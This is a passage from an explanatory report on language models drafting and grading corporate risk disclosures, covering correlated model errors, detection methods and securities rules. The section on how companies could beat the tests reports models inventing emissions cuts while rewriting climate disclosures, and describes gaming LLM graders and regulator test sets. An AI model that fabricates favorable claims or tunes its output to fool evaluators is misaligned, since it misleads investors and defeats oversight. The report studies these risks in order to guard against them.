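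Varied prompts probably do more to prevent uniform opinions than false facts. An analyst could ask about the packaging rules in ten different ways and get the wrong date, 2028, every time. A different model could help with the date, but it would help less with a false figure that the company reports for its own debts. Whichever model it runs on, the analyst's software can check that figure only if it has another document to compare with the report.

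### How often models are wrong together

Researchers often study shared errors with multiple-choice questions, because they can check whether two models that are both wrong chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong on the first set, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

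The 60% figure covers only questions that both models answered incorrectly, so it doesn't measure how often a checker misses errors. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who didn't know the answer would probably favor those too.

Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But if the pattern has continued, the remaining mistakes are more likely to be shared by several models.

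Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so rejecting them wasn't necessarily an error. The simulation is still a useful comparison for disclosures because it shows that 20 readers using randomly chosen models can overlook many of the same things.

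Legal questions are closer to what a 10-K contains. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often outvoted the correct answer.

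Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same ability. The answer counted as correct was the one that most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable minority opinions.

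Correlations between pairs of models can understate the risk that they all fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including many of the leading models of June 2026, on open-ended math problems. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A calculation based on the correlation between every pair predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen problems are not many, but the finding suggests that some questions are difficult for all models in a way that pairwise comparisons don't reveal.

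Gorbett and colleagues found that using checking software from a different developer did surprisingly little to prevent shared errors. They used two methods of reading a model's judgment from its internal activity. With the first, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, that share was slightly higher for models of different families. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A company should therefore choose a checker mainly for its accuracy, and test it together with the drafting model before relying on the pair.

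### Where models disagree

Different models can score the same disclosure differently. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different developers score managers' answers in 1,946 earnings calls by large US companies on qualities such as sentiment, clarity and political risk. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the calls was only 0.52, and about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that were consistent across models.

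The models' disagreement is good evidence against the fear that all AI readers will reach the same conclusions. It was high even on a task with explicit rules, with an average correlation of 0.23 when the models had to count specific words and divide by the length of the text. Language models are known to count poorly in long texts, so arithmetic errors may explain part of this disagreement.

The models' scores agreed most on sentiment, which many investors' programs measure, with an average correlation of 0.85. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that scores from newer and more powerful models differed less, although a substantial gap remained. Models that score a manager's integrity differently can still make the same errors of fact. Seven analysts' programs could give a company seven different scores for clarity and all wrongly report that the packaging rules start in 2028.

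### Four models that missed the same clauses

The most relevant evidence comes from 10-K filings. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) used four models to search 15,600 filings from 2000 to 2025 for numerical thresholds in debt covenants, which are promises that a borrower makes to a lender. A typical covenant might limit debt to four times annual earnings, and a company that crosses that threshold may give its lenders power over the business. All four models gave the same answer for about 89% of the filings, and a process that reviews only disagreements would have accepted every one of those answers.

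Gun then had newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI read a sample of the filings in full. Among filings in which all four earlier models had found no threshold, an estimated 5% did contain one (margin of error 2.5% to 9.2%). All four had missed the threshold in about one in eight of the filings that contained one. The newer models found 16 such filings in the main sample, and each miss had a cause that the four earlier models shared.

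| Why all four models missed the threshold | Filings |
|---|---|
| It was outside the passages that the models received | 5 |
| It was a formula, and the software counted only plain numbers | 2 |
| The instructions didn't ask for that kind of clause | 8 |
| All four found it, but a page break made the software reject their quotations | 1 |

These causes lie in the software and instructions around the models. A better model would have made little difference, since no model can find a clause in a passage it never receives. Drafting tools could have the same weakness. If a vendor's product sends only the first 50 pages of each contract to the model, its customers' reports will tend to omit anything after page 50, even if each customer chooses a different model.

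Models can also make the same error of judgment. In another 56 filings, all four found a threshold but classified it as something other than an ordinary debt covenant, most often as a regulator's capital rule. A different model did help here, as Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, which Gun added later, counted 41 of the 56 correctly.

A shared rule can change a study's conclusions with little effect on how often the models agree. When the count covered only the main text of each 10-K, the share of filings with a threshold rose by about 13 percentage points between the early 2000s and the early 2020s. When it also covered the attached debt contracts, the rise was under 8 points. Overall agreement among the four models barely changed, from 89.2% to 88.9%.

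The 5% estimate depends on a fairly broad definition of a threshold. It falls to about 1% when counting only plain tests that the borrower must keep meeting. The tools that found the errors were also language models, so they may have missed some clauses, although Gun settled their disagreements by hand and checked a small sample of clauses.

*From Prompt to Variable* (Gun, 2026), a companion paper, justifies that caution. Two models and two people judged whether 100 replacement quotations kept the meaning of the originals. The models agreed with each other on 86 and the people on 83, so the models looked at least as reliable. But on six of the 86, both people disagreed with the models' shared answer.

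### Why a summary can't restore missing facts

Even good reading software can't make up for a vague disclosure if that disclosure is its only source. Suppose the frozen-food company whose warehouse lease is running out and a competitor that owns its warehouse both write, "Problems at our storage facilities could disrupt supply." Software that summarizes only this sentence can't tell the companies apart because its input is the same for both.

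Information theory has a general version of this point, called the data processing inequality. If a summary depends only on the disclosure, then

I(facts; summary) ≤ I(facts; disclosure),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can make a fact easier to find, which is valuable in a long 10-K, but it can't reveal more about the company than the disclosure does.

Software that fills in a detail missing from a disclosure is guessing from what is typical. Suppose 100 companies describe their warehouses in the same sentence, without saying whether they own or rent them, and 70 own while 30 rent. Software that always fills in ownership will be wrong about all 30 renters and make them look safer than they are. An omission shared by many companies can therefore lead many readers to make the same errors.

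Readers can recover a missing fact if it exists in another document. In one filing that Gun describes, the main text of the 10-K gave no debt limit, but an attached credit agreement capped a debt ratio at 4.00 to 1.00. A summary of the main text alone could not have supplied that number. To learn what is in a lease that the company never published, an investor would have to ask the company or find another source.

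### What analysts do with AI

Analysts are supposed to do this wider research, and AI seems to help them do more of it. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) studied FactSet, a financial data company that added an AI assistant to its platform in December 2023. They compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, before and after the change. The data covered 46,853 pairings of a report and a US company, from January 2022 to October 2024.

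After the change, reports that cited FactSet used 26% more distinct sources than before, relative to the other reports. They also covered 24% more topics, and more of them appeared within three days of an earnings announcement. This counts against the idea that analysts with AI just repeat what the company tells them. But the additional sources may not be independent, because several charts can come from the same database. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, which is the kind of concentration that worries Chiu.

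The analysts' forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to their peers'. The loss was concentrated among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. When Xue and colleagues gave the same information to a statistical program, its forecasts did not get worse. They conclude that the information was sound but that busy analysts lacked the time to check it and weigh conflicting signals. This may also explain the opposite result from the Italian ban on ChatGPT, where forecasts got worse when analysts lost the tool. An assistant can help by saving time on routine work, but it can overload busy people if it gives them more material to check.

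The study identified reports that cited FactSet but couldn't observe who used the assistant. It also can't show whether analysts made the same mistakes, because it measured each forecast against those of other analysts covering the same company. If they had all relied on the same false figure, their relative accuracy would not have changed. The result still matters for shared errors because overloaded analysts are less likely to catch a false statement that their software has accepted.

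### Has it happened?

None of these studies documents a case in which many companies' filings repeated one language model's error. Chiu's argument is hypothetical. The experiments tested models on exam questions, math problems and existing documents, and none examined errors in disclosures that a model had drafted.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that the risk is small. Even the highest estimate of AI's share of new disclosure text in 2024 was 4.5%, so shared errors had few opportunities to appear. Companies seldom say which model they used, and someone who found the same mistake in several filings might reasonably blame a law firm's template or a news article.

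There is also good reason to expect few cases of shared error, because the claims that many companies are most likely to get wrong together, about laws and accounting standards, are the ones that lawyers and auditors know best. A lawyer whose client must spend $3 million to comply with a rule will probably check when it takes effect. Shared errors seem more likely on subjects that few reviewers know well, such as a new sustainability rule in a foreign country.

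## How can readers and regulators detect the loss?

An investor who wants to know whether a disclosure leaves something out will learn more by looking for the missing information than by finding out who wrote the text. Even a perfect AI-text detector would flag some informative disclosures and pass a lot of boilerplate, because language models can write detailed reports and lawyers can write boilerplate. Looking for missing information takes more work, because the text alone doesn't show what was omitted and the reader has to compare it with something else.

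### A procedure for one report

Here is an invented ferry operator's risk section from last year:

> "We run eleven ferries, four of them more than 30 years old. Our contract with the state, which provides 35% of our revenue, ends in June 2027. Storms closed our northern route for 19 days."

This year's version covers more risks:

> "Our vessels are aging, and mechanical failures could interrupt service. We depend on government contracts that we may be unable to renew on favorable terms. Severe weather and cyberattacks could disrupt our operations. Fuel made up 28% of our operating costs, and we do not hedge against rising prices."

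The new section reads well, and every sentence in it is true. An investor can check it in four steps without knowing who or what wrote it.

The investor first lists the facts in last year's section that are missing from this year's: the size and age of the fleet, the contract's share of revenue, its end date, and the storm closure. The company may have had good reasons to drop some of these. The closure is no longer recent, and the company may have sold its oldest ferries. But the contract's end date matters more now because it is a year closer. The investor searches the rest of the 10-K and finds the contract's share of revenue in the notes to the accounts, but no end date.

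Next, the investor reads the same section in three competitors' reports. The ferry company's sentences about mechanical failures, government contracts, weather and cyberattacks could appear unchanged in any of them. Two of the competitors state when their largest contracts end. Ferry companies can evidently publish such dates without much harm, so it is harder to excuse this one for omitting its date.

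The investor then lists the facts that only this section provides. Fuel's share of costs doesn't count, because anyone can calculate it from the accounts. The only fact left is that the company doesn't hedge against rising fuel prices. An investor with many reports to read might set a threshold, such as one new fact for every two risks. This section lists five risks, so it would fail. The threshold is only an illustration. An honest company with little to report could also fail it, so a low count is just a reason to read further.

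Finally, the investor checks the section against a list of known events. Ideally, a colleague who hasn't read the section compiles the list from news reports, court records and government websites. Suppose an engine fire put one ferry out of service for six weeks in March, and the state invited rival bids for the contract in August. The section's warnings cover both events in general terms but identify neither. If the rest of the 10-K doesn't mention them either, the investor has good reason to ask the company about both.

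The last step can find omissions that the others miss. Last year's report can't reveal a fact that the company has never disclosed, and competitors' reports don't help if the whole industry leaves it out. But this step works only if someone outside the company recorded the event. None of the four steps would catch a safety problem that only the company's engineers know about.

A language model can speed up the comparisons as long as the investor has it quote the passage that supports each answer and then checks the quotations.

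### Grading thousands of reports

Nobody can do all this by hand for every listed company, so researchers have used language models to grade the text. Jaworski and Sutton did this for 9,821 annual reports that 1,362 UK companies published between 2020 and early 2026. Software picked out passages containing AI terms. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then identified those that described AI as a risk and graded each on the three-level scale, which runs from boilerplate to passages that explain the harm and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

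Of the 2025 reports, 41.2% mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% reached the top level. Most of the others that mentioned it were not boilerplate. Among all the reports that mentioned AI as a risk, 78.5% were in the middle and only 11.0% were at the lowest level. The typical company identified a relevant area, such as new AI regulation, but didn't elaborate, so readers learned only a little.

These results depend on how well the model's judgments match a careful reader's. Jaworski and Sutton checked them on 474 passages from 30 reports by 15 companies. The model found 97% of the passages that described AI as a risk. It flagged about 120 passages in total, and 98 of them (82%) did describe AI as a risk. It did much worse at sorting the risks into ten categories. On average, the model and the human reader agreed on only about a third of the categories that either one chose for a passage.

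Those figures concern a passage's topic. The levels of substance are harder to check, and Jaworski and Sutton treat them as approximate because the line between the middle and top levels is subjective. One person labeled the sample and later re-examined only the passages where the model disagreed, so any mistake they both made would have stayed in the labels. The sample came from large companies' reports published in 2023 and 2024, so it can't show how well the method works on smaller companies or earlier reports.

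Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 US 10-Ks and found a similar rise. The share of companies with an AI term in their risk factors grew from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Only two of 385 randomly chosen matches had nothing to do with AI. Their evidence on disclosure quality is much weaker. They closely read 444 sentences from 50 companies and noticed boilerplate in every group, but they acknowledge that they had no systematic way to measure it. Their impression agrees with Jaworski and Sutton's results, but it doesn't provide a US figure comparable to the 4.3%.

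The two studies also suggest a simple test, comparing what a company writes about the same subject in different sections. In the US study, 26% of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in their business description. Some may have copied a fashionable warning, although a bank that uses no AI can still lose money to criminals who use it. The opposite mismatch may be more worrying. Of 20 UK reports from data infrastructure companies in 2025, 11 described using AI and only two mentioned it as a risk. This sample is too small to judge the industry, but it gives investors some companies to question. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues have published a free web tool that extracts sentences from SEC filings by keyword, company, year and section, so anyone can make this comparison for US companies.

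Grading covers only what companies chose to write, and better models won't remove that limit. Jaworski and Sutton found that just four of 9,821 reports described harm an AI system had already caused. The reports alone can't show whether such harm was rare or companies left it out.

### Checking filings against outside events

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed US companies. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI systems, which relies on media reports. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and event-driven SEC filings from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

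| Most specific disclosure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A related legal matter, but not the incident | 3 |
| General language about the kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The 278 may overstate coverage because the standard was low. A company met it by naming either the kind of technology or the kind of harm, and the language matched both in only 84 cases. For example, if a company's chatbot had given someone dangerous medical advice, a sentence about chatbots and copyright would have been enough.

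The few incidents that companies disclosed mostly had financial or legal consequences. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges from closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring its self-driving car unit, Cruise. Companies disclosed none of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors, even as a related legal matter.

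The search seems to have been fairly thorough. Chincholikar and Chawla read in full all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents for which they had found only general language or nothing, and they found no missed disclosures. With only 40 cases, the true miss rate could still be about 7%, or roughly 20 of the 300 such incidents. The three legal matters are less certain, because a second person who coded them independently put each in a different category.

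The low number of disclosures doesn't show that companies broke any rules. No general US rule required them to report AI incidents during the period. Securities law focuses on material information, and companies judge whether an uncertain event is material by considering both its probability and its size. A lawsuit with a 10% chance of costing $20 million has an expected cost of $2 million, which is trivial for a company that earns $10 billion a year but serious for one that earns $5 million.

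Materiality matters a great deal here because Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and a mistake that would embarrass a small company may have no visible effect on their profits. The results fit this explanation. The five companies with the most incidents, these four and Amazon, disclosed three of their 254 incidents, counting disclosures of related legal matters, while the other 16 disclosed four of 53. These numbers are too small to prove much, and some companies may still have left out things investors would have wanted to know. Companies may also have told investors about some incidents in earnings calls or press releases, which the study didn't search.

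A regulator could get a clearer answer by starting with events that plainly mattered, such as a recall, a large fine or a sharp fall in the share price, and checking whether the company identified them in its next filing. Software could do some of the searching. *DeepGreen* (2025) describes a system that looks for greenwashing by Chinese companies. Its language model was more often correct when it could retrieve outside evidence.

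Neither Jaworski and Sutton nor Chincholikar and Chawla recorded how companies drafted their texts, so their studies can't show that AI drafting caused the gaps. The changes over time don't suggest that it did, either. The share of incidents that companies disclosed showed no clear trend across the years, although seven disclosures are too few to reveal one. About 10% of the UK reports that mentioned AI as a risk reached the top level in both 2024 and 2025, while AI drafting was probably spreading.

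### What a regulator could add

Regulators have two advantages over most investors: they receive every company's filings, and they can ask companies for facts that aren't public. The simplest way to use the filings is to calculate the same measures for every company each year. Aikawa and Yoshida (2026) tried this in *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality*, which followed 1,977 listed Japanese companies from the 2015 financial year to 2024. In 2019, Japan's regulator changed its rules to require companies to describe risks specifically, in plain language, and in keeping with their strategy. The table compares averages before the reform with those from 2020 onward.

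| Measure of the risk section | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length (before = 100) | 100 | 163 |
| Specific terms as a share of content words | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Share of words in boilerplate sentences | 32.9% | 32.8% |
| Similarity to the previous year's section | 0.957 | 0.922 |
| Overlap in vocabulary with the strategy section | 0.213 | 0.268 |

After the reform, companies updated their risk sections more and tied them more closely to their strategies, but the added text was no less formulaic than the old. Because the sections grew so much, the total number of specific terms probably rose by around 45%, even though their density fell. A regulator would learn more from these measures together than from only the last two rows, which suggest the reform succeeded, or only the density of specific terms, which suggests it failed.

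Averages can also hide which companies changed. Aikawa and Yoshida found that the fall in specificity came largely from the upper end of the range, while the added length came largely from the lower end. A regulator worried about AI drafting should watch the most informative reports especially closely, because they contain the most detail that could be lost. The Japanese averages can't show an effect of AI, since they combine years before and after ChatGPT's release.

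Regulators could also look for clusters of matching claims. Software would extract each claim about the outside world, such as the date a law takes effect, and group the claims by subject regardless of wording. If 60 companies described the same packaging rule, for example, 48 might give its start date as January 2027 and 12 as January 2028. Regulators could then check the official text once to find out which companies were wrong, even if they were the majority.

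The number of companies that share an error also helps explain it. Twelve companies would rarely get the same date wrong independently, so they probably relied on a common source. The regulator would have to ask them whether that source was a language model. No published study appears to have tested this method on company disclosures.

A third approach tests the drafting tool before companies rely on it. The regulator invents a company and writes its contracts, board minutes and insurance claims, including perhaps 50 facts that investors would want to know. The tool drafts the risk factors from these records, and reviewers calculate

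share kept = planted facts stated correctly / all planted facts,

share invented = statements with no basis in the records / all statements checked.

Invented records make it easy to look for bias. If half the planted facts are bad news and the tool keeps 22 of the 25 good ones but only 14 of the 25 bad ones, it makes the company look healthier than it is. The regulator could also remove a single record, such as a report of a chemical spill, and see whether the draft changes. Because the company is invented, the model can't have read about it in training, and nobody has to handle a real company's secrets. But 50 facts give only a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points if the tool keeps 80% of them. With 20 invented companies and 50 facts each, the margin would shrink to about 2.5 points, or somewhat more if the tool tends to lose several facts from the same document.

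Nobody appears to have run the full test on disclosures. The Auckland researchers used an invented forestry company, but they gave ChatGPT no awkward facts to keep or drop. The closest trial comes from social work. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turn invented facts about 87 clients into 3,137 case notes. They wanted records that researchers could share without exposing real people, but they also checked whether the notes preserved the facts. A language model judged that the notes properly reflected 81.3% of the facts and contradicted 3.8%.

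Simple word matching found only 68.7% of the concrete facts and 41.3% of the less concrete ones, so a regulator who relied on it would mistake many paraphrases for omissions. The 81.3% figure doesn't predict how a tool would perform on a 10-K, which is far longer and should leave out facts that don't matter to investors. Reviewers would therefore have to decide which facts are material before they see the draft.

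Researchers have also tested whether models make things up. In *AI Analyst* (2025), a model wrote market reports from a known set of data, and some of the reports mentioned months or technical indicators that weren't in the data. *FAITH* (2025) uses real annual reports, whose correct figures are known, to test whether models make up numbers when they work with financial tables. A regulator could adapt this method cheaply because the reports are already public, but the method doesn't show what a model leaves out when it drafts.

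### Using several models and people

Regulators will probably want language models to read filings too, since no agency has enough staff to check every sentence. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could do this in *FilingLoop*, using past letters from SEC staff to companies. They reconstructed 380 rounds of review involving 96 companies, most of which were preparing to go public. One AI agent had to find the gaps in a filing without seeing the staff's comments. Another played the company's lawyers and could request missing facts and revise the text.

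The staff's comments contained 6,099 separate requirements that the final documents could meet. The agents met 24.3% of them, or 28.0% when they could learn from earlier cases. These figures understate how many gaps the reviewing agent found, because a requirement counted only if the other agent also fixed the problem. About half the requirements depended on facts from the company, so the agents could not have met them through better reading alone. A single model graded the results, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often people agreed with its grades.

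Models seem more reliable when they answer narrow questions, such as whether a section gives a contract's end date, than broad ones, such as whether the section is informative. In a pilot for *FinReportBench* (2026), three experts gave all 75 AI-written financial reports the lowest rating for readiness, even though the prose was generally fluent. The researchers then developed a checklist of 35 observable items. Using it, judges from three model families reproduced the experts' ordering of reports almost perfectly.

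Several models can still make the same mistake, as the four that missed the same debt covenants did. People should therefore read a random sample of the filings that every model passed, as well as those on which the models disagreed. They should do so before seeing the models' answers, because a confident summary may steer them toward the same oversight. It would also help to include some filings with a fact deliberately removed. If the models and people together find only 30 of 50 such omissions, a clean result is weak evidence that a filing is complete. Researchers have tried parts of this, such as second readers and full readings of random samples, but there doesn't appear to be a published trial of the full procedure on disclosures.

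### How companies could beat the tests

Tests based on wording are the easiest to beat. If a regulator looks for text that resembles competitors' reports, a company can have a model paraphrase its boilerplate. If readers compare this year's report with last year's, the company can hide an important deletion by rewording every paragraph, so that the deletion is one change among hundreds. Or it can remove only a few details each year. Readers can guard against these tactics by listing the facts in both versions and comparing the lists.

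Companies can inflate a count of facts by adding irrelevant ones. The ferry operator could pass the illustrative threshold by adding the year it opened each terminal, but none of those dates would help an investor value the company. Someone therefore has to judge whether each new fact matters. Companies can also game the comparison between sections by repeating terms from their strategy in their risk factors.

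Grading by language models is vulnerable to manipulation because companies can use the same models. Jaworski and Sutton published their instructions to Gemini, so other researchers can repeat the work, but any company can also grade its own draft and revise it until the grade improves. *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection* (Braun, Ong and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing detection models typically rely on surface patterns that work poorly on unfamiliar text. A drafter who learned those patterns could use them to make an empty disclosure look substantive.

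Drafting tools could also introduce false claims, which are worse than boilerplate. In *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), researchers told language models to make companies' climate disclosures look greener. Even when the models were told to stay accurate, several of the rewritten texts contained invented emissions cuts and actions that the companies hadn't taken. In other cases, the models replaced useful information with platitudes. A company that only wanted a better grade could get false claims without asking for them if the model had learned that numbers and named projects score well. Checking a sample of the details against the company's records would catch many false claims.

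A company can also prepare for a test that compares its filings with outside events. Chincholikar and Chawla use nine categories of technology and nine of harm. A company that mentioned all 18 in its risk factors would have general language covering any incident in those categories without describing an actual one. Regulators should therefore give credit only when a filing identifies the event, and should check where it does so, since few investors will find an engine fire disclosed on page 140 of an attached contract.

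Searches for matching claims work only if companies make claims that someone can check. A company could replace "January 2027" with "in the coming years" and drop out of the comparison. A regulator who punished wrong dates but ignored missing ones would encourage the vagueness that the tests are supposed to find.

Developers could tune their drafting tools to do well on a regulator's invented companies without improving the disclosures they draft for real ones. The regulator would need to keep its test records secret and replace them often. It should also test each tool with the settings and instructions that companies use, because a company could buy a tool that had passed and then tell it to avoid unnecessary detail.

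If companies know which models a regulator uses to read filings, they can test hundreds of versions of a paragraph and submit the one that passes. They can't do this with human readers chosen at random, which is another reason to keep some people in the process. Outside records are even harder to manipulate because the company doesn't write them. But it can sometimes keep an event out of them, for example by settling a dispute before anyone sues.

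## What do the rules require, and what remedies are proposed?

US and UK rules on company reports already favor disclosing specific risks over generic ones. The rules apply equally whether a lawyer or a language model writes the text, and boilerplate has been common for years despite them. Most of the remedies below would therefore have to change how people draft disclosures as well as how their software does.

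### Generic risks under US and UK rules

The main US rule on risk factors is Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC rules that cover most of the prose in a 10-K. The rule, as reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors* (2025), requires companies to discuss the material factors that make their securities risky and to concisely "explain how each risk affects the registrant", meaning the company. They may include risks that could apply to any company, but must put these at the end under the heading "General Risk Factors". If the discussion exceeds 15 pages, the company must also put a summary of up to two pages near the front.

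The SEC now only discourages companies from presenting generic risks, but an earlier version of its rule prohibited them, at least on paper. Corporate Compliance Insights traces the rule to 1964 guidance that told companies selling speculative securities to summarize the main risks in short paragraphs. A later version, quoted in course materials from UTCLE, the University of Texas's program for practicing lawyers, included the instruction "Do not present risks that could apply to any issuer or any offering."

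The SEC added the 15-page threshold for requiring a summary of risk factors in 2020. According to Atkins, some companies may have cut their risk factors to stay under it, but many more kept the long version and added a summary, and many large companies' sections grew. Atkins voted in 2005 to extend risk factors to annual and quarterly reports, and recalls that the commissioners expected two or three pages. Language models make it even easier to keep the long version, because they can write the summary in seconds.

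US law also gives companies a reason to be specific. The safe harbor in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives a company a defense against investors' lawsuits over a failed forecast if it labeled the forecast as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. Suppose a toy maker forecasts 8% growth. A warning that "competition could affect results" would probably not count as meaningful, since courts have held that boilerplate doesn't. A warning that two retailers provide 45% of sales and haven't placed their holiday orders would be much more likely to count.

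But the toy maker can also win if investors fail to prove that it knew the forecast was false. A company with empty warnings may therefore escape liability, which weakens its incentive to write better ones.

UK company law requires directors to describe their company's principal risks in a strategic report. In its guidance on that report, the FRC asks for descriptions specific enough that shareholders can understand why each risk matters to the company. The guidance is not binding, so a description that is too vague to meet it doesn't necessarily break the law.

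### What the SEC proposed in 2026

In May, the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) proposed exempting most companies from providing risk factors in their periodic reports. The proposal would divide companies into two main groups and extend the lighter requirements for small and new companies to everyone outside the top group. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026) explains that the top group would consist of companies that have filed reports for at least five years and have at least $2 billion of shares held by outside investors. The SEC estimates that about 81% of companies would fall outside that group and so be exempt.

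The remaining companies account for about 93.5% of the value of publicly held shares, so most of investors' money would still be in companies that had to describe their risks. The exemption would mainly affect small and young companies, which also seem to use AI drafting the most. The exemption might not shorten their reports much. Gibson Dunn notes that many already exempt companies publish risk factors anyway, because the warnings may help them in court. Companies with that motive have little reason to cut generic warnings.

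In his February speech, Atkins suggested a shared list of general risks and a new safe harbor, under which a company would not be liable for failing to disclose the effects of publicized events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies. Lawyers who keep many unlikely risks in a report for fear of liability would then have less reason to worry about deleting some of them.

An event can affect most companies, but to different degrees. A new tariff might raise costs slightly for most retailers, but one that buys 90% of its furniture from the targeted country has something specific to tell investors. A loosely worded safe harbor might protect that retailer if it said nothing. A safer rule would protect only omissions about an event's general effects and leave companies liable for hiding unusual exposure, although lawyers would then argue about what counts as unusual.

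Investors are wary of new safe harbors. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports that companies and industry groups asked the SEC for them, and that the New York City Comptroller's Office replied that "Liability drives reliability". *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026), from the law firm Foley, says the shared list would work only if investors could easily find it and trusted that companies weren't using it to become less transparent.

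None of this is law yet. The SEC invited comments on all of Regulation S-K until April 13, 2026, according to JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K*. The SEC's agenda scheduled a broad disclosure proposal for October, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda*, and Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* listed risk factors among the proposal's possible subjects. The SEC doesn't appear to have published that proposal by early December. Its *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November, would change the rules on executives' pay in several parts of Regulation S-K but would not change Item 105. Companies now preparing their 10-Ks for 2026 will therefore probably have to follow the existing rule.

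### Who is responsible for AI-drafted text

No major securities regulator appears to require companies to disclose that a language model drafted their disclosures. The closest rule is in the EU's AI Act, which requires organizations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. But the duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. An annual report may not count as that kind of text, and even if it does, a company could probably meet both conditions.

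Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's enforcement chief is looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. This scrutiny concerns what companies tell investors about AI in their business, and does not require them to disclose who or what wrote a risk factor.

A company is responsible for what it publishes, whatever software it used. Chiu explains that UK companies face lawsuits and regulatory penalties for false statements generated by AI, as they do for any others. A company can negotiate a contract that makes the software's developer bear some of the cost, and Chiu suggests this for claims of copyright infringement. Such a contract doesn't prevent investors from suing the company.

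Investors may still find it hard to win a lawsuit. Under section 90A of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act, a company is liable for a misleading statement in its annual report only if a senior manager knew that it was misleading or was reckless about it. US investors who sue over a 10-K usually have to prove something similar. If a model invents a figure and nobody notices, the outcome may depend on whether the court considers it reckless to publish an unchecked AI draft. The FRC's survey suggested that the senior managers whose knowledge matters most may be the least aware of AI drafting. Regulators can act more easily because many of their rules don't require proof of dishonesty.

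Chiu warns that if a company's report closely resembles a competitor's, investors and regulators may argue that it doesn't reflect the company's own position, and the competitor may complain of copyright infringement. But she adds that if many companies' reports are drafted with the same few models, it becomes unclear who copied whom, and the copyright claims get weaker.

Companies are unsure what regulators expect. Interviewees told the FRC's researchers that uncertainty about acceptable use was a key barrier to adopting AI. In some organizations, it wasn't clear how far staff could use AI in published text, or how much oversight and disclosure that use required. The FRC plans to publish case studies of how companies use AI and to "support and engage where the market needs clarity", but it has not responded with new rules.

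Companies may want roughly that. *Your Precocious Intern*, a study by the reporting consultancy Falcon Windsor and the technology firm Insig AI, drew on discussions with 40 large UK companies. Turner reports in *New Research Warns Against AI Use in Corporate Reporting* that participants did not want more regulation, but would have welcomed a clear signal from the FRC or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator. They would have welcomed even a reminder that directors' existing duties still apply.

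### Disclosing the model and the oversight

Chiu wants regulators to go further and make companies disclose whether they used generative AI in their reporting, which model, and how they oversaw it. Regulators could then find out which models are becoming dominant and whether companies that use them produce similar reports. Fund managers, brokers and rating agencies would have to tell the FCA periodically which models they use and for what, and the FCA would sample their analyses for signs that they were all reaching the same conclusions. Social-media personalities who give investment tips would also have to declare their use of AI.

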